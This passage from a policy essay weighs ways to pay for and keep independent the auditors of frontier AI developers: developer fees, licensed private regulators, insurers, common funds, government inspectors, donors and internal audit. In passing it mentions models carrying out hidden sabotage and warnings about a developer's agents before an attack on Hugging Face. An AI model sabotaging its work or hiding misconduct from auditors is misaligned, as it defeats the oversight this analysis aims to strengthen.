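They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, while matters that change more slowly, such as safety culture, would get periodic reviews. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be months out of date when published, since the developer has 30 days to publish the report and may release a new model in that time.

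Several of the co-authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look critically at their case for a larger audit industry, but less of a reason to doubt the levels, which mostly show the limits of what such organisations do now.

### Developers that pay, and licences for their auditors

All these standards leave open who should pay. The simplest answer is to let the developer keep paying, with added safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop around for a lenient firm. They also want the auditors themselves to be audited by a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal.

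The PCAOB's inspections of financial audits suggest that a similar body for AI audits would find many deficiencies. The board reported that about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, even though the auditors were licensed firms that knew their work might be checked. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks riskier ones.

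The case for having developers pay auditors is mostly practical. Developers have the money and benefit from a credible audit, and a private market may grow faster than a government department. The safeguards can reduce hidden ties and careless work, but the auditor still hopes to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues themselves want other ways of paying explored urgently.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a more ambitious version called "regulatory markets". The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete on cost and the quality of their methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a similar system, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

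*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, agrees that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. But it argues that current proposals have a basic flaw, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition could then reward the most lenient verifier instead of the most skilled one.

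Legal benefits for certified developers could make the flaw worse, because the more a certificate helps in court, the more a developer will pay for one that is easy to get. The essay describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut in which certification by one of up to five approved verifiers would help a developer in court. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. The essay counts that bill as a failure, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September 2026. The final text drops the shield and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case.

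Under Hadfield's proposal, the government holds the private regulators responsible for results, so a developer can hire a lenient one only until the government takes its licence away. The FRONTIER Act shows how this might work. The government would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

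Whether the threat works depends on how often the government detects leniency. Suppose a verifier makes $5 million a year from a developer and would lose $100 million if it lost its licence. Being lenient to keep the developer for another year is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 5 percentage points. For hidden sabotage, the increase might be much smaller, because a disaster that exposes the leniency may never come or may come too late. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

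A strict licensing rule could also create a new bias towards recommending too many fixes. A verifier that recommended dozens after every assessment would have a defence if anything went wrong, but the important warnings would be harder to find.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a model has to pay for the harm, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more if its safeguards are bad. The Hartford Steam Boiler company used this approach in 1866, when it began inspecting the boilers it insured.

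Suppose an insurance policy covers up to $1 billion of damage. A model with good safeguards has a 0.1% chance each year of causing that much damage, and one with poor safeguards has a 2% chance. The insurer should expect to pay out $1 million a year on the first and $20 million on the second. If its inspector is lenient and mistakes the second for the first, and the insurer charges a $2 million annual premium, it will lose $18 million a year on average, whereas an ordinary auditor who made the same mistake would still collect its fee.

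This removes much of the reason to please the client, but it brings other biases. An insurer cares about the losses it has to cover, which may leave out harms that are hard to price or to trace to one company. It also has no financial reason to reduce losses above the policy limit. The insurer in the example would pay $1 billion whether an accident caused $1 billion or $50 billion of damage, so it would gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the damage from the higher figure to the lower one.

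When disasters are rare, insurers can also take a long time to learn that their prices are too low. The insurer that undercharged for the dangerous model would have an 82% chance of seeing no claim in ten years. Its managers might take the profits as proof of good judgment, and competitors might cut their prices to match.

The market for AI insurance may also not develop without help. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to decide quickly. They also want public buyers to require AI developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Compulsory insurance would create demand, but it would work only if some insurer were willing to sell enough cover to have a serious stake in the outcome.

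### Common funds, governments and donors

The Gujarat experiment by Duflo and colleagues suggests another way to make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an administrator would assign auditors at random. If three firms could do the work, each would expect a third of it, regardless of what it had reported last time. The experiment is the strongest evidence for this method, although it did not test the method on its own.

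Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. The state could in principle collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

Under random assignment, an audit firm cannot lose a client for being strict or for being lazy, so somebody has to repeat part of its work to check it. The draw may assign a biology specialist to examine a coding model, unless the administrator first sorts firms by skill. Administrators could also favour certain firms when deciding which ones enter the draw.

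Industries tend to resist having a third party choose who checks them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, instead of letting issuers choose. Congress replaced the plan with a requirement that the Securities and Exchange Commission study the question, and the commission never set up the board.

Governments can also employ the auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. A plant cannot choose its inspector or withhold payment because of a bad report. The commission moves inspectors after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. Supporters of government inspection can point out that officials have legal powers that contractors lack.

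However, officials also face pressures. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or that uses their models in its armed forces, may not want an embarrassing finding. FAA managers overruled their own experts on Boeing's behalf even though Boeing did not pay their salaries. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough technical skill or move quickly enough.

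Donations can replace the developer's fee without a new law, and METR has raised large sums this way. But donors may have strong views about AI, or investments in it, and an evaluator may learn which findings bring in more money. A donor can also lose interest, which would be a problem if the law required an audit every year. Donations may be better suited to paying for checks on the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that donors, companies and insurers fund these checks.

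These methods can be combined. A state could require access, pay ordinary auditors from a common fund, and have its own staff repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. Insurers could also do their own inspections. If they kept charging high premiums to developers that had passed audits, the discrepancy would be worth investigating.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Large companies often have an internal audit department that works all year, whereas outside audits happen at intervals. The department is separate from the teams whose work it examines. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board of directors, which hires and fires the head and approves the department's budget. This matters because a manager who wants to release a model should not be able to dismiss the person checking its safeguards.

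Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argued that an internal audit department could find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk, give the board a more accurate picture, and offer employees somewhere to take their concerns. He acknowledged that there was little evidence of how well internal audit works in practice, and that a company might set up a department mainly for show.

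An internal auditor at OpenAI could have taken the early warnings about its agents straight to the board before the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel whose contents go to the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. This could help, but a quarterly report could come too late for an incident that develops in three weeks.

Internal auditors cannot replace outside ones, because they work for the company and report to directors who want it to succeed. But an outside auditor could start with the internal auditors' reports and ask what management did about each finding.

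### Few experts, and many of them recent employees

The people best able to find hidden problems at an AI developer have often worked at one. Auditors may be lenient toward colleagues at a developer where they used to work or hope to work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods before people can move from a developer to its auditor or the reverse.

An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law is much narrower. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the auditee on the subject of the audit in the past year, and individual auditors may not look for a job with the auditee until the audit ends.

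Suppose that 100 people outside the developers can competently investigate sabotage, and that 40 of them left one of four leading developers in the past year, ten from each. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the wording matters:

| Who may not audit a given developer | People left |
|---|---|
| Anyone who worked at any leading developer in the past year | 60 |
| Anyone who worked at that developer in the past year | 90 |
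| Only the three of those ten who worked on the subject of the audit | 97 |

The strictest rule excludes 40% of the experts, including those with the most current knowledge. The narrowest excludes hardly anyone but still prevents the clearest conflict of interest, people judging their own recent work. Developers are attractive employers, so some experts might refuse to become auditors if they were banned from taking jobs with developers for a year afterwards. The table does not include this effect.

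US accounting law puts more of the burden on the audit firm. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm may not audit that client until a year has passed. This gives the firm its own reason to monitor whether its auditors are negotiating jobs with clients. The rule works when another large firm can take over the audit, which may not be possible in AI.

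Lawmakers have made other allowances for the shortage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee once added mandatory audits to the state's main frontier AI bill, SB 53, but delayed them until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. The EU code lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified. That exception is understandable, but it gives developers less reason to help new evaluators get started.

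Auditing firms can also share staff through subcontracting and joint teams, which Brundage and colleagues suggest where no single organisation has all the skills it needs. Someone who recently left the developer could then explain how its systems work to colleagues who have never worked there, and leave the verdict to them.
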